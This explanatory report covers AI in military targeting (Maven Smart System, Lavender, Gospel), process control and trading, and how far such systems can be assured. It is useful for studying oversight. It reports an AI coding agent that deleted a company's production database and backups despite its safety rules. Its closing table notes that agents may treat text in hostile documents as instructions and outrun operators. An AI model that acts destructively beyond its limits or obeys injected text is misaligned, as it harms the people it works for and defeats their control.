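# AI in military targeting, industrial process control and algorithmic trading: what is deployed and how far it can be assured

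## What the three kinds of system decide, and what it means to assure them

Machine learning is a way of building a program by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Armed forces use programs built this way to help choose targets, chemical companies use them to run parts of a plant, and trading firms use them to decide what to buy and sell. A mistake in these settings can kill people, wreck equipment or lose a great deal of money, so somebody has to judge beforehand whether the program is good enough to rely on. That judgement rests on assurance, which is the work of giving justified confidence that a system will do what its users require in actual use.

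The decisions are often small. In a military headquarters, software compares drone images of a building with other reports, rates it a probable ammunition store and adds it to a list of sites recommended for attack. An officer reads the entry and accepts or rejects it. The United States military's Maven Smart System supports this kind of work. In a chemical plant, a program reads the temperatures along a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points, and opens a steam valve by three per cent. Nobody approves the change, and a minute later the program reads the sensors again and makes another. ENEOS, a Japanese group, uses a learned controller this way at one of its plants. On a stock exchange, a trading model predicts that a share's price will fall over the next few seconds, and the program around it sends an order to sell 500 shares.

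### Advising and acting

The officer's software is a decision-support system, which recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. The plant uses closed-loop control, in which software reads sensors and moves the equipment without a person approving each move. The trading program also acts on its own.

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, gives a finer scale. At the lowest level, a system only supplies information. At the next level, it gives advice, which an operator must actively accept. Under limited control, it takes simple actions within fixed bounds, such as moving a single valve, and an operator can veto them. A fully autonomous system plans long sequences of actions across several pieces of equipment, with little oversight. The officer's software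 gives advice, and the valve controller has limited control. A trading program may have limited control or be fully autonomous, depending on how much of the strategy it works out itself.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that systems that only advise are the safest kind. It argues that criticisms of one type of military system often fail to carry over to another. With weapons that choose their final target themselves within limits set by people, the main worry is whether the machine is reliable and predictable. Decision-support software can be just as unreliable, and people may also hand over a grave judgement to it or be swayed by how a recommendation appears on the screen, even though every decision remains formally theirs.

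Systems also differ in how developers build them. The learned core of a system is a model, which developers produce by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as using examples to repeatedly adjust a model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. For a program that recognises vehicles, the examples might be photographs that people have labelled "truck" or "bus". Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. For the distillation column, the score might rise with the product's purity and fall with steam use.

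A large language model is trained on text to read and write language, and developers can connect it to other software. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own sources and tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes working with little or no human oversight in its definition of an agent.

Each of these models works within a larger system of sensors, screens, fixed limits, procedures and people. Adelard thinks it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in the learned component alone, and concludes that the case for using it must be mainly about the whole system.

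### The assurance case

An assurance case is the standard form in which engineers set out a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), industries such as nuclear power, defence and car-making have used safety cases for six decades. Stroud's *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (2026) gives later dates for Britain. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set a goal of safe workplaces without prescribing how to reach it, so employers needed a way to show that they had met it. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, offshore operators had to submit a safety case showing that they had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable.

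In Stroud's small example, the claim is that a car is roadworthy. The evidence is the certificate from its annual inspection, which it passed on 10 April 2025 at 51,744 miles with no defects listed. The argument is first that an inspector checked the parts on which safety depends and found them sound, and second that those parts will stay sound until the certificate expires on 25 April 2026.

The car went back to the garage on 14 April 2026, after another 5,696 miles and while its 2025 certificate was still in force. It passed again, but this time the inspector noted a nail in a front tyre and a cracked rear lamp. The 2025 certificate was genuine and the inspection behind it was competent, but nobody could have learned of the nail from it. The certificate would have remained valid even if a worse nail had made the car dangerous.

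The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which Stroud quotes, defines an argument as valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and as sound only if those premises are in fact true. The argument about the car is valid, but its soundness depends on the premise that nothing important changes between inspections, and the inspection gives no evidence for that.

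### When the test differs from the use

Learned models have the same weakness, and it is harder to spot than a nail. Take a program that recognises military trucks in drone images (the figures are invented). The developer trains and tests it on images of which nine in ten show full daylight, where it is right 98 per cent of the time. The rest show dusk, where it is right 80 per cent of the time. Its test score is

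0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 80 = 96.2 per cent.

The unit that receives the program flies half its missions at dusk. There the expected score is

0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 80 = 89 per cent.

The share of wrong answers has nearly tripled, from 3.8 to 11 per cent, although the program is the same and every test result was reported honestly. A claim that it gets fewer than one image in twenty-five wrong, though true on the test set, is false for this unit.

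This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Adelard mentions ordinary causes such as changes in how a plant runs and the ageing of a sensor. Developers can guard against some of it by training on a wider range of conditions, but Adelard warns that this may reduce accuracy in the conditions that matter most.

The usual defence is to define an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which developers have shown that a system works and its owner allows it to act. For a valve controller, the envelope might include a band of temperatures and flow rates, which ordinary software can check. For the truck recogniser, it would include the lighting, and deciding automatically whether an image is well enough lit is a hard problem. Limits also don't capture how often each condition occurs. In the example above, dusk was inside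 the tested range, but its frequency changed. Adelard therefore asks that the description of the operating environment cover the distribution of inputs as well as their limits.

There are far too many possible images to test a model on all of them. Nor can a tester safely assume that a model which handles two similar inputs correctly will handle everything between them, because a learned model's output often jumps irregularly as the input changes. British nuclear regulators ran a pilot project on these problems. *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*, from World Nuclear News, reports that the project's recommendations include assuming by default that existing training data is no longer adequate when a system moves to a new operation or phase.

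### Five questions for an assessor

Somebody who has to judge one of these systems can work through five questions.

1. What does the system decide?
2. How often is it wrong?
3. Who can notice an error and stop it in time?
4. What limits the harm if nobody does?
5. What shows that the system still works after a change?

It can be hard to say exactly what a machine-learning system decides. For conventional software, somebody writes down which output should follow from which input. Developers turn to machine learning largely where nobody can do that, and they start from a loose requirement such as "find the military trucks". As Adelard points out, the training data then becomes the specification in practice, and it may not match what the buyer had in mind. This also makes the error rate hard to define. If a truck carried shells last week and carries vegetables today, two careful people may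 disagree about whether the program was wrong to flag it, and until they agree, nobody can say whether to count it as an error.

A person can catch an error only by recognising it, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this harder. Adelard says this bias can build up when users see the system do well on easy cases and then trust it on hard ones, or when they go on trusting it after conditions have drifted and its performance has fallen. Operators who have sat through many false alarms may instead ignore the real one. Even an alert supervisor needs enough time, and a safe state to bring the system to. Adelard gives the example of the safety driver in a self-driving car, who must both see that the car is going wrong and stop it before it hits something. Adelard also notes that organisations often put a human "in the loop" to carry the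 liability, while expecting that person to resolve faults that are hard to see or explain.

If nobody catches the error, the harm depends on the independent safeguards, which are protections that still work when the system they protect against has failed. For example, a mechanical stop can keep a valve from opening past a certain flow, whatever the software commands. But the stop does not show whether the controller is any good. Adelard points out that a random number generator would be equally harmless behind such limits, so the owner still has to show that the learned controller is worth having.

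It is easy to assume that a safeguard is independent when it is not. Stroud cites the company PocketOS, whose founder, Jer Crane, reported in April 2026 that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups with a single command. The backups gave no protection because the same command could reach both them and the database. The agent had also been given safety rules, which it listed accurately afterwards. Stroud quotes a post-mortem that concludes that a control is broken by design if it relies on the agent itself to confirm an irreversible action.

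Changing a learned model is difficult because it has no separate parts to repair. When programmers fix a fault in conventional software, they can usually work out which functions the fix affects and retest those. Retraining a model alters its behaviour across all inputs in ways that nobody can yet predict, and Adelard expects new errors to appear as old ones go. Test results for the old version therefore don't carry over to the new one. A model that keeps learning in service is even harder to assure, since its owner would have to show in advance that everything it might turn into is safe, which Adelard regards as infeasible in most cases. Sometimes the owner doesn't control when the model changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many applications depend on another company's language model, which that company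 may update without notice. In defence, there is pressure to make deliberate changes often. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, contrast military platforms, which governments buy on a timescale of decades, with the software and models on board, which have to change within days or hours.

How hard each question is depends on the sector. The table gives typical cases, and the times are rough orders of magnitude.

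| Sector | Time available for a decision | Can anyone undo an error? | Does an opponent or competitor react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military targeting | Minutes or less for a moving target, days for a planned strike on a building | No, once the weapon has hit | Yes: the enemy hides, moves, sets out decoys and jams signals |
| Industrial process control | Seconds to hours, depending on the process | Usually, if the correction comes early; not after an explosion or a toxic release | Not normally, though an intruder may attack the control system |
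| Algorithmic trading | From well under a millisecond to days, depending on the strategy | Partly: the firm can trade back, often at a loss | Yes: other traders respond, many of them with algorithms of their own |

The factor in the last column affects how long evidence stays useful. A distillation column obeys the same physics whether or not a learned controller runs it, so last year's test results still count for something if the equipment and raw material are the same. An enemy who works out what the targeting software recognises will change the input it receives. Sofia and colleagues accept that engineers have proven many of the relevant methods in car-making, manufacturing and energy, but want those methods tested against adversaries before armed forces depend on them. Trading firms also face competitors who react, and at the fastest speeds no person can review an order before it goes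 out. A supervisor can set limits in advance and switch the program off, but some orders will already have traded by the time it is off.

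## How targeting-support software works and who uses it

Several people have to review the building that software rated a probable ammunition store before anyone attacks it. Armed forces had procedures for this long before machine learning. The United States uses the joint air tasking cycle for strikes by aircraft. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, give its lead time as 72 hours and describe the Army's cycle for artillery and missiles as much simpler. When a target is about to move, staff have to go through similar steps in minutes.

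### One target from first image to damage assessment

The first step is collection. Intelligence staff decide what they want to know and send a drone to film the building and everything around it. For years, there were too few people to watch the footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images.

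Machine learning came in at the next step, detection. An image-recognition model draws a yellow box around each object in the video that it classifies as a possible target, and an analyst accepts or corrects the label. The model can detect trucks, and perhaps an earth bank around a loading bay, but not shells under a roof. Calling the building an ammunition store is an inference about its use, and some of the evidence for it has to come from other sources.

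Fusion software converts reports from different sensors into a common format and places them on one map, so the analyst can open the building's entry and find a satellite image, an intercepted call and an informant's report beside the drone's detection. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that before such software, people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

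Reports that appear next to each other on a map may come from the same source. In an invented example, one in ten buildings of this type in the area holds ammunition, and the drone detection is four times as likely for a building that holds ammunition as for one that doesn't. The detection raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31 per cent. If the informant's report is equally strong evidence and the informant doesn't know about the drone, the odds rise to 16:9, or 64 per cent. But if the second report is a summary that another office wrote after watching the same video, it adds nothing, and the probability stays at 31 per cent. The analyst has to trace where each report came from to know which figure applies.

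An analyst who is satisfied nominates the building for the target list, giving a description, coordinates, the evidence and a reason for attacking it. Software can fill in much of the nomination form and sort the nominations by the commander's priorities.

Then the staff match the target to a weapon. Maven's recommendation software ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. Specialists work out which munition, fuse and aiming point would destroy the store, and estimate the blast radius and who is likely to be inside it.

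A military lawyer advises whether the building is a lawful military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and a commander decides. Software can help by marking places that nobody may attack. Maven outlines these in blue, along with friendly forces, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. But the lawyer and the commander work largely from the file that the earlier steps produced, so if the file is wrong and the building is a vegetable warehouse, they may review the case carefully and still approve an attack on it.

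After approval, a user can send the strike order from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. Combining the systems removes copying errors, but it may also remove a few chances for someone retyping coordinates to notice something odd.

Drones and satellites then film the result, and analysts judge whether the weapon destroyed the building and whether to attack again. This damage assessment is a poor check on whether the target was correctly identified. A large second explosion would suggest that the building held ammunition, but its absence would prove little, and a hole in the roof looks much the same whatever was inside. A headquarters can therefore carry out thousands of strikes without learning how many targets it misidentified.

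### The parts of Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in April 2017 under Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work as an effort to label objects in drone footage. Google supplied technology at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which sells software for combining and analysing data, became the main industrial partner. "Maven" can mean the whole programme, including the development of recognition models, or Maven Smart System, the platform that shows users what those models find.

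The platform gets its detections from image-recognition models, which developers trained on millions of labelled images. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles maps and satellite imagery for the American government, oversaw the production of these models.

The shared display shows the detections on a map with data from other sources. At Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. All users see the same live picture and can use it to check labels, assign tasks, choose a weapon and watch the strike.

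The language model came later, through a Palantir product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can question it in ordinary language, give it documents to analyse and set up assistants for particular jobs. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. For the ammunition store, the model might flag truck visits on each of the four nights before a bombardment. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report from October 2026, quotes unnamed people, some of whom said the models helped to identify potential targets. One, who had seen Palantir demonstrate Maven, said officials often used it when compiling one-page briefs for their superiors.

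These parts fail in different ways. A recognition model may label a bus as a truck. The display may show a two-year-old report that is no longer correct. A language model may write a fluent summary that includes a claim none of the documents support. An officer who receives only the one-page brief cannot check that claim by inspecting a yellow box.

### Users and funding

Palantir's May 2024 contract, worth up to $480 million, initially covered five of the US military's combatant commands (DefenseScoop, 2026). By early 2026, all the combatant commands had licences. The official count of Maven Smart System users rose from 20,000 in 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. The last two figures come from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The number of users thus doubled about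 every seven months, close to Palantir's claim of every six.

In 2024 Palantir's chief technology officer told a congressional committee that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users. Tom's Hardware's reporting suggests a lower figure. It says the 20,000 users in 2025 were four times the number in March 2024, which would put the earlier number at about 5,000. The company may have been counting accounts, and the military only active users.

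Many of these people are not involved in choosing targets. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application, and that a new licence has let all its commands have accounts since 1 October 2026.

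On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, ordered that Maven become a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own line in the Pentagon's long-term budget. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, the change was to take effect by the end of September. Oversight would pass from the geospatial agency to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office within 30 days, and the Army would handle future contracts with Palantir. The 2027 budget request included 2.3 billion dollars for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. It isn't publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. On 22 September, Harper was still describing the move as something Feinberg had ordered.

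### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven's value comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which first tried it in August 2020, without much success. A 2024 analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory found that the corps could later match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date this to 2022, while CSIS links the assessment to the corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024.

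The comparison measured how many staff a headquarters needed for a given amount of targeting work, not how often they identified targets correctly. It also compared exercises with a war, and sensors, networks and weapons had all improved in the two decades between them, so machine learning can't account for the whole difference. The figure of 20 excludes the people elsewhere who label images, train the models and maintain the software.

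Later claims about speed come from several kinds of source, and each leaves something important out.

| Claim | Source | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Over 2,000 targets identified and bombed with Maven's help in the first 96 hours of the 2026 Iran war | Defense officials, in Terrill | How many of them planners had already listed before the war |
| 13,000 targets struck in 38 days of that war | Stanley, an official, in Harper | How many were what the staff believed them to be |
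| Up to 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour | The geospatial agency's director, in Tom's Hardware | How many of them people accept |
| Targeting ten times faster with image recognition, and five times faster again with language models | An anonymous official of the agency, quoted by Manson, in CSIS | Which task, and what the starting point was |

The strike rate Stanley gave works out to about 340 a day. At 1,000 recommendations an hour, Maven could supply a day's targets in about 20 minutes, so either it seldom runs at that rate or people reject most of what it proposes. That rate also limits the time for review. If a cell of 20 reviewed every recommendation, each person would have 72 seconds per target, though nobody has claimed that a real cell works that way. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without losing analytical rigour, but gives no measurement of that rigour. In Army figures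 that Bloomberg published in 2024, the software was much worse than soldiers at recognising tanks.

### The dispute over Claude

Maven's first language model was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Maven runs on classified networks, where few models are available, and Anthropic was the first leading developer to install one there. Palantir announced the arrangement in November 2024, and the Pentagon expanded its work with Anthropic under a July 2025 contract.

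When the two sides renegotiated that contract, the Pentagon demanded the right to any lawful use of Claude, and Anthropic refused to give up its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Neither ban appears to cover software that recommends targets for a person to approve, so the dispute was not about Maven's stated purpose, but it still affected Maven. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which obliges the Pentagon's suppliers to remove Claude from what they provide to it, and set a six-month deadline. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the Pentagon had to replace a component of its main targeting platform during a war. It had no obvious replacement, because, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI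 had become the second developer approved for classified settings only that week.

MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic on 27 August against the government's broader restrictions, but that an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude.

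Officials and anonymous sources give different accounts of when Claude left Maven. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. The BBC's sources, among them former defence officials and contractors, said the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and several described it as embedded in Maven. Both accounts could be true if the late use took place outside Maven. But the Pentagon had a reason to present the change as quick and complete, and outsiders can't check what the anonymous sources had seen.

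Michael said that Maven's users now have newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and that they liked ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. These reports don't establish whether the new models summarise intelligence as accurately as Claude did. Palantir says that its software can work with many different models. Lauren Kahn of CSET, a former defence official, told the BBC that the slow removal of Claude shows these things are "not just plug and play". Even when a new model is easy to connect, someone still has to repeat the tests.

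The Pentagon also wants language models to take on longer tasks. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 listed a project called Agent Network, which would develop agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The Pentagon announced the network in June. An agent working on the ammunition store might choose which reports to fetch, compare them and draft the nomination. Its reviewer would then have to check for information the agent had overlooked, as well as checking the draft. The announcement is a statement of intent and does not show that any command uses such agents on real targets.

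### NATO and Ukraine

NATO bought its own version, MSS NATO, in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. Little is public about the data and models behind it, and they may differ from those in the American system despite the shared name.

Delta, Ukraine's counterpart to Maven's display, gathers reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on one map. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2024 that Avengers, a recognition program that works with Delta, was finding about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in video. The program may well have counted some vehicles more than once.

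Ukrainian forces also put recognition software on the drones themselves. The pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar estimated in a March 2025 CSIS study that this raised the share of attacks that succeed from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The software steers the drone by closed-loop control. The pilot chooses the target, but once the link is lost, nobody can intervene if the software starts following a different vehicle.

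### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military has publicly described the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack. It said in a November 2023 statement that the system uses automatic tools to produce targets quickly, and that its recommendations are meant to match an analyst's identification. A match is weak evidence that the recommendation is correct if the analyst sees the recommendation first, because automation bias would also produce a match. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021.

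Almost everything known about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the software scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. Staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found the label right in about 90 per cent of cases, after which the army approved general use of the lists. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

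If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, a team of 20 could review all 37,000 names in a little over ten hours. The error rate depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham's sources said the software sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers whose communication patterns resembled those of militants, or people who had been given a militant's old phone. One of them said the developers had applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely when choosing the training data. If the checkers used the same loose definition, the measured error rate would be too low.

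The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and military directives. A few days after the article appeared, *The Guardian* reported on a 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find unknown members of a group by their resemblance to known ones. He also said that people, not the software, made the decisions.

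The lecture makes the first part of the denial hard to accept as it stands, though it does not confirm the figures in Abraham's article. The military's account of its rules and the officers' account of 20-second checks could both be accurate, because analysts may not have carried out the independent examinations the rules require. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how often they rejected one would be much better evidence than either account.

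## Measuring how often targeting software is wrong

The argument over Lavender was partly about what its checkers counted as a correct label. Any accuracy figure for targeting software depends on a similar choice. "Accurate" can mean that the software found an object, that it identified the object correctly, or that the attacker could lawfully strike the object.

### Finding, naming and judging

Suppose a drone films a lorry beside a warehouse. The software has found the lorry if it draws a box around it, and has named it correctly if it labels it "military truck" and the lorry belongs to an army. A tester can score both results against images that people have labelled. Whether anyone may attack the warehouse is a legal question. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a building is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution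 to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A photograph isn't enough to determine whether the warehouse meets both conditions, and its status may change overnight.

During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria, Maven's recognition software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were friends driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Even if Barakat's account is true, a tester would score the detection as correct, because there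 was a vehicle on the road.

Other errors arise when people or software connect two pieces of information. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), from the American research organisation CNA, describes a pilot who wrongly matched information about a threat to a place where there were civilians and friendly troops, then attacked that place. A test that scores image labels would not have revealed this kind of mistake.

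### The published figures

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024, when Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. On a snowy day, Maven's accuracy could fall to 30 per cent. The soldiers missed about one tank in six, so human analysts' labels are an imperfect standard for measuring the software's errors.

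These numbers are out of date. CSIS writes that, by all accounts, Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the corps' exercises of 2023 and 2024, but it gives no accuracy figure. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published a newer figure. Jon Bateman, introducing an interview with Katrina Manson for the Carnegie Endowment during the Iran war, said the government won't tell the public how these systems work, or whether they work at all.

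Older results in Manson's book show how much the models' performance depended on the setting. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan managed only 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood out against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The software also performed poorly with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's article, cites the same book for the finding that the first generation of models detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 per cent.

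Read literally, Bloomberg's percentages are the share of real tanks that the software recognised, so they leave out how often it saw a tank where there was none. The 90 per cent that Abraham's sources reported for Lavender is the share of flagged people whom the checkers thought it had labelled correctly. It leaves out everyone the software missed. The figures measure different things, so nobody can use them to rank the two systems.

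### Why most nominations can be wrong

A commander who receives a list of nominated sites needs to know what share of them are genuine. That share depends on both the software and how rare genuine sites are.

Take 1,000 candidate buildings, of which 50 hold ammunition. The software finds 84 per cent of the genuine stores and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other buildings. (The 84 per cent borrows the soldiers' score for tanks, and the 5 per cent is invented.) It therefore nominates

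0.84 × 50 = 42 genuine stores, and

0.05 × 950 = 47.5 buildings that hold no ammunition.

Of about 90 nominations, only 47 per cent are correct, and the software has missed eight stores. In general, if *g* is the share of candidates that are genuine, *s* the share of genuine sites that the software finds and *f* the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then

share of nominations that are correct = *gs* / (*gs* + (1 − *g*)*f*).

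The table keeps *s* at 84 per cent and *f* at 5 per cent and changes only the number of genuine stores.

| Genuine stores among 1,000 buildings | Stores found | False nominations | Share of nominations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 15% |
| 50 | 42 | 48 | 47% |
| 200 | 168 | 40 | 81% |
| 500 | 420 | 25 | 94% |

A developer might test the software on images in which half the buildings are ammunition stores and accurately report that 94 per cent of the buildings it nominated as stores were stores. If a headquarters then runs the same software over a city where one building in a hundred is a store, about six in seven of its nominations will be wrong.

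Developers can set the software to flag a building only when its score is very high. If it then wrongly flags 1 per cent of the buildings that are not stores, and finds 60 per cent of those that are, the original 1,000 buildings yield 30 correct flags and about 10 false ones. The share of flags that are correct rises sharply to 76 per cent, but the software now misses 20 stores instead of eight. Commanders and lawyers have to decide how to weigh a missed store against an attack on the wrong building before a tester can say which setting is better.

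Faster screening produces more errors a day even if the error rates stay the same. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. At the rates in the first example, screening 5,000 buildings a day instead of 1,000 would produce about 240 false nominations instead of 48.

An enemy can also change the rates. Suppose the enemy adds 50 decoys to the original 1,000 buildings, and the software flags 80 per cent of them. That adds 40 false nominations, and the share of nominations that are correct falls from 47 to 32 per cent. If the enemy also camouflages the real stores well enough to cut detection to 60 per cent, the share falls to about 26 per cent. New terrain can have a similar effect. With detection at 30 per cent, the figure reported for the Philippines, the software would find 15 stores among the original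 buildings, and three-quarters of its nominations would be wrong. The original test score would not reflect any of these changes, because testers measured it on the old images.

A unit can check the software's error rates on local images by having analysts label a random sample of them before seeing the software's output. The sample must include images the software did not flag, so that analysts can find what the software missed.

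### How the Pentagon tests

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government teams that test such software during development. It says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are hard to predict. Developers also change the systems so quickly that a test result may describe a version no longer in use.

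The guidebook therefore brings testers in early and has them work outwards from the data. Applied to the software that looks for ammunition stores, its approach runs roughly as follows:

1. Testers help write the requirement. "Finds ammunition stores" is too vague, so they would ask for a detection rate and a false-flag rate in named conditions, and check that someone could actually run the test.
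2. They examine the training and test images, including how people labelled them and which conditions are missing.
3. They score the trained model, using a confusion matrix, a table that sets true labels against predicted ones. In the first example its four cells would hold 42 stores found, 8 missed, about 48 false flags and 902 buildings correctly left alone.
4. They test the whole system with its users, including whether people trust it as much as its performance deserves.
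5. They keep testing after the system enters service.

Simulation can reproduce conditions that are rare or dangerous to stage. Formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a design has a stated property, can supplement physical tests. A proof might show that the software never sends a nomination without coordinates, but not that the building at those coordinates holds ammunition. The first edition leaves fuller treatment of generative AI, which includes language models, to later releases.

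A legal weapon review determines whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make this determination. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Reviewers ask, for example, whether a commander can direct the weapon at a specific military objective. For a missile that picks out vehicles by itself, they need the testers' error rates to answer. The review covers a type of weapon in its expected uses, so a lawyer still has to judge each attack.

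Software that only recommends buildings as targets fits this procedure awkwardly because it isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, although it arguably belongs to the "means or methods of warfare" that Article 36 also covers. A treaty on autonomous weapons may not close this gap. In November 2026 states were deciding at a United Nations conference whether to begin negotiating one. Bot Mutiny, relaying Shabibi, reports that the definition under discussion requires one system both to select a target and to strike it, which would exclude Maven.

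### Agents and the eight assumptions

When the Pentagon announced Agent Network in June 2026, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing methods could fulfil such a promise. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test, and found eight assumptions that are less reliable for agents. The table applies these assumptions to agents that prepare target files.

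| What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent makes up its own plans, and two that look alike may have very different consequences |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses its sources as it works, and a hostile document may contain text that it treats as an instruction |
| The connected databases and tools stay the same | Someone can connect another database, or another agent, after approval |
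| Repeated runs are independent samples of one stable process | A small early difference alters every later step |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory changes its behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities, and a sensible change can look just like a misreading of the commander's intent |
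| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Agents pass each other free text, and reports that are sound separately may contradict each other |
| An operator can understand the system and stop it in time | Work may move too fast, through too many agents, for one person to follow |

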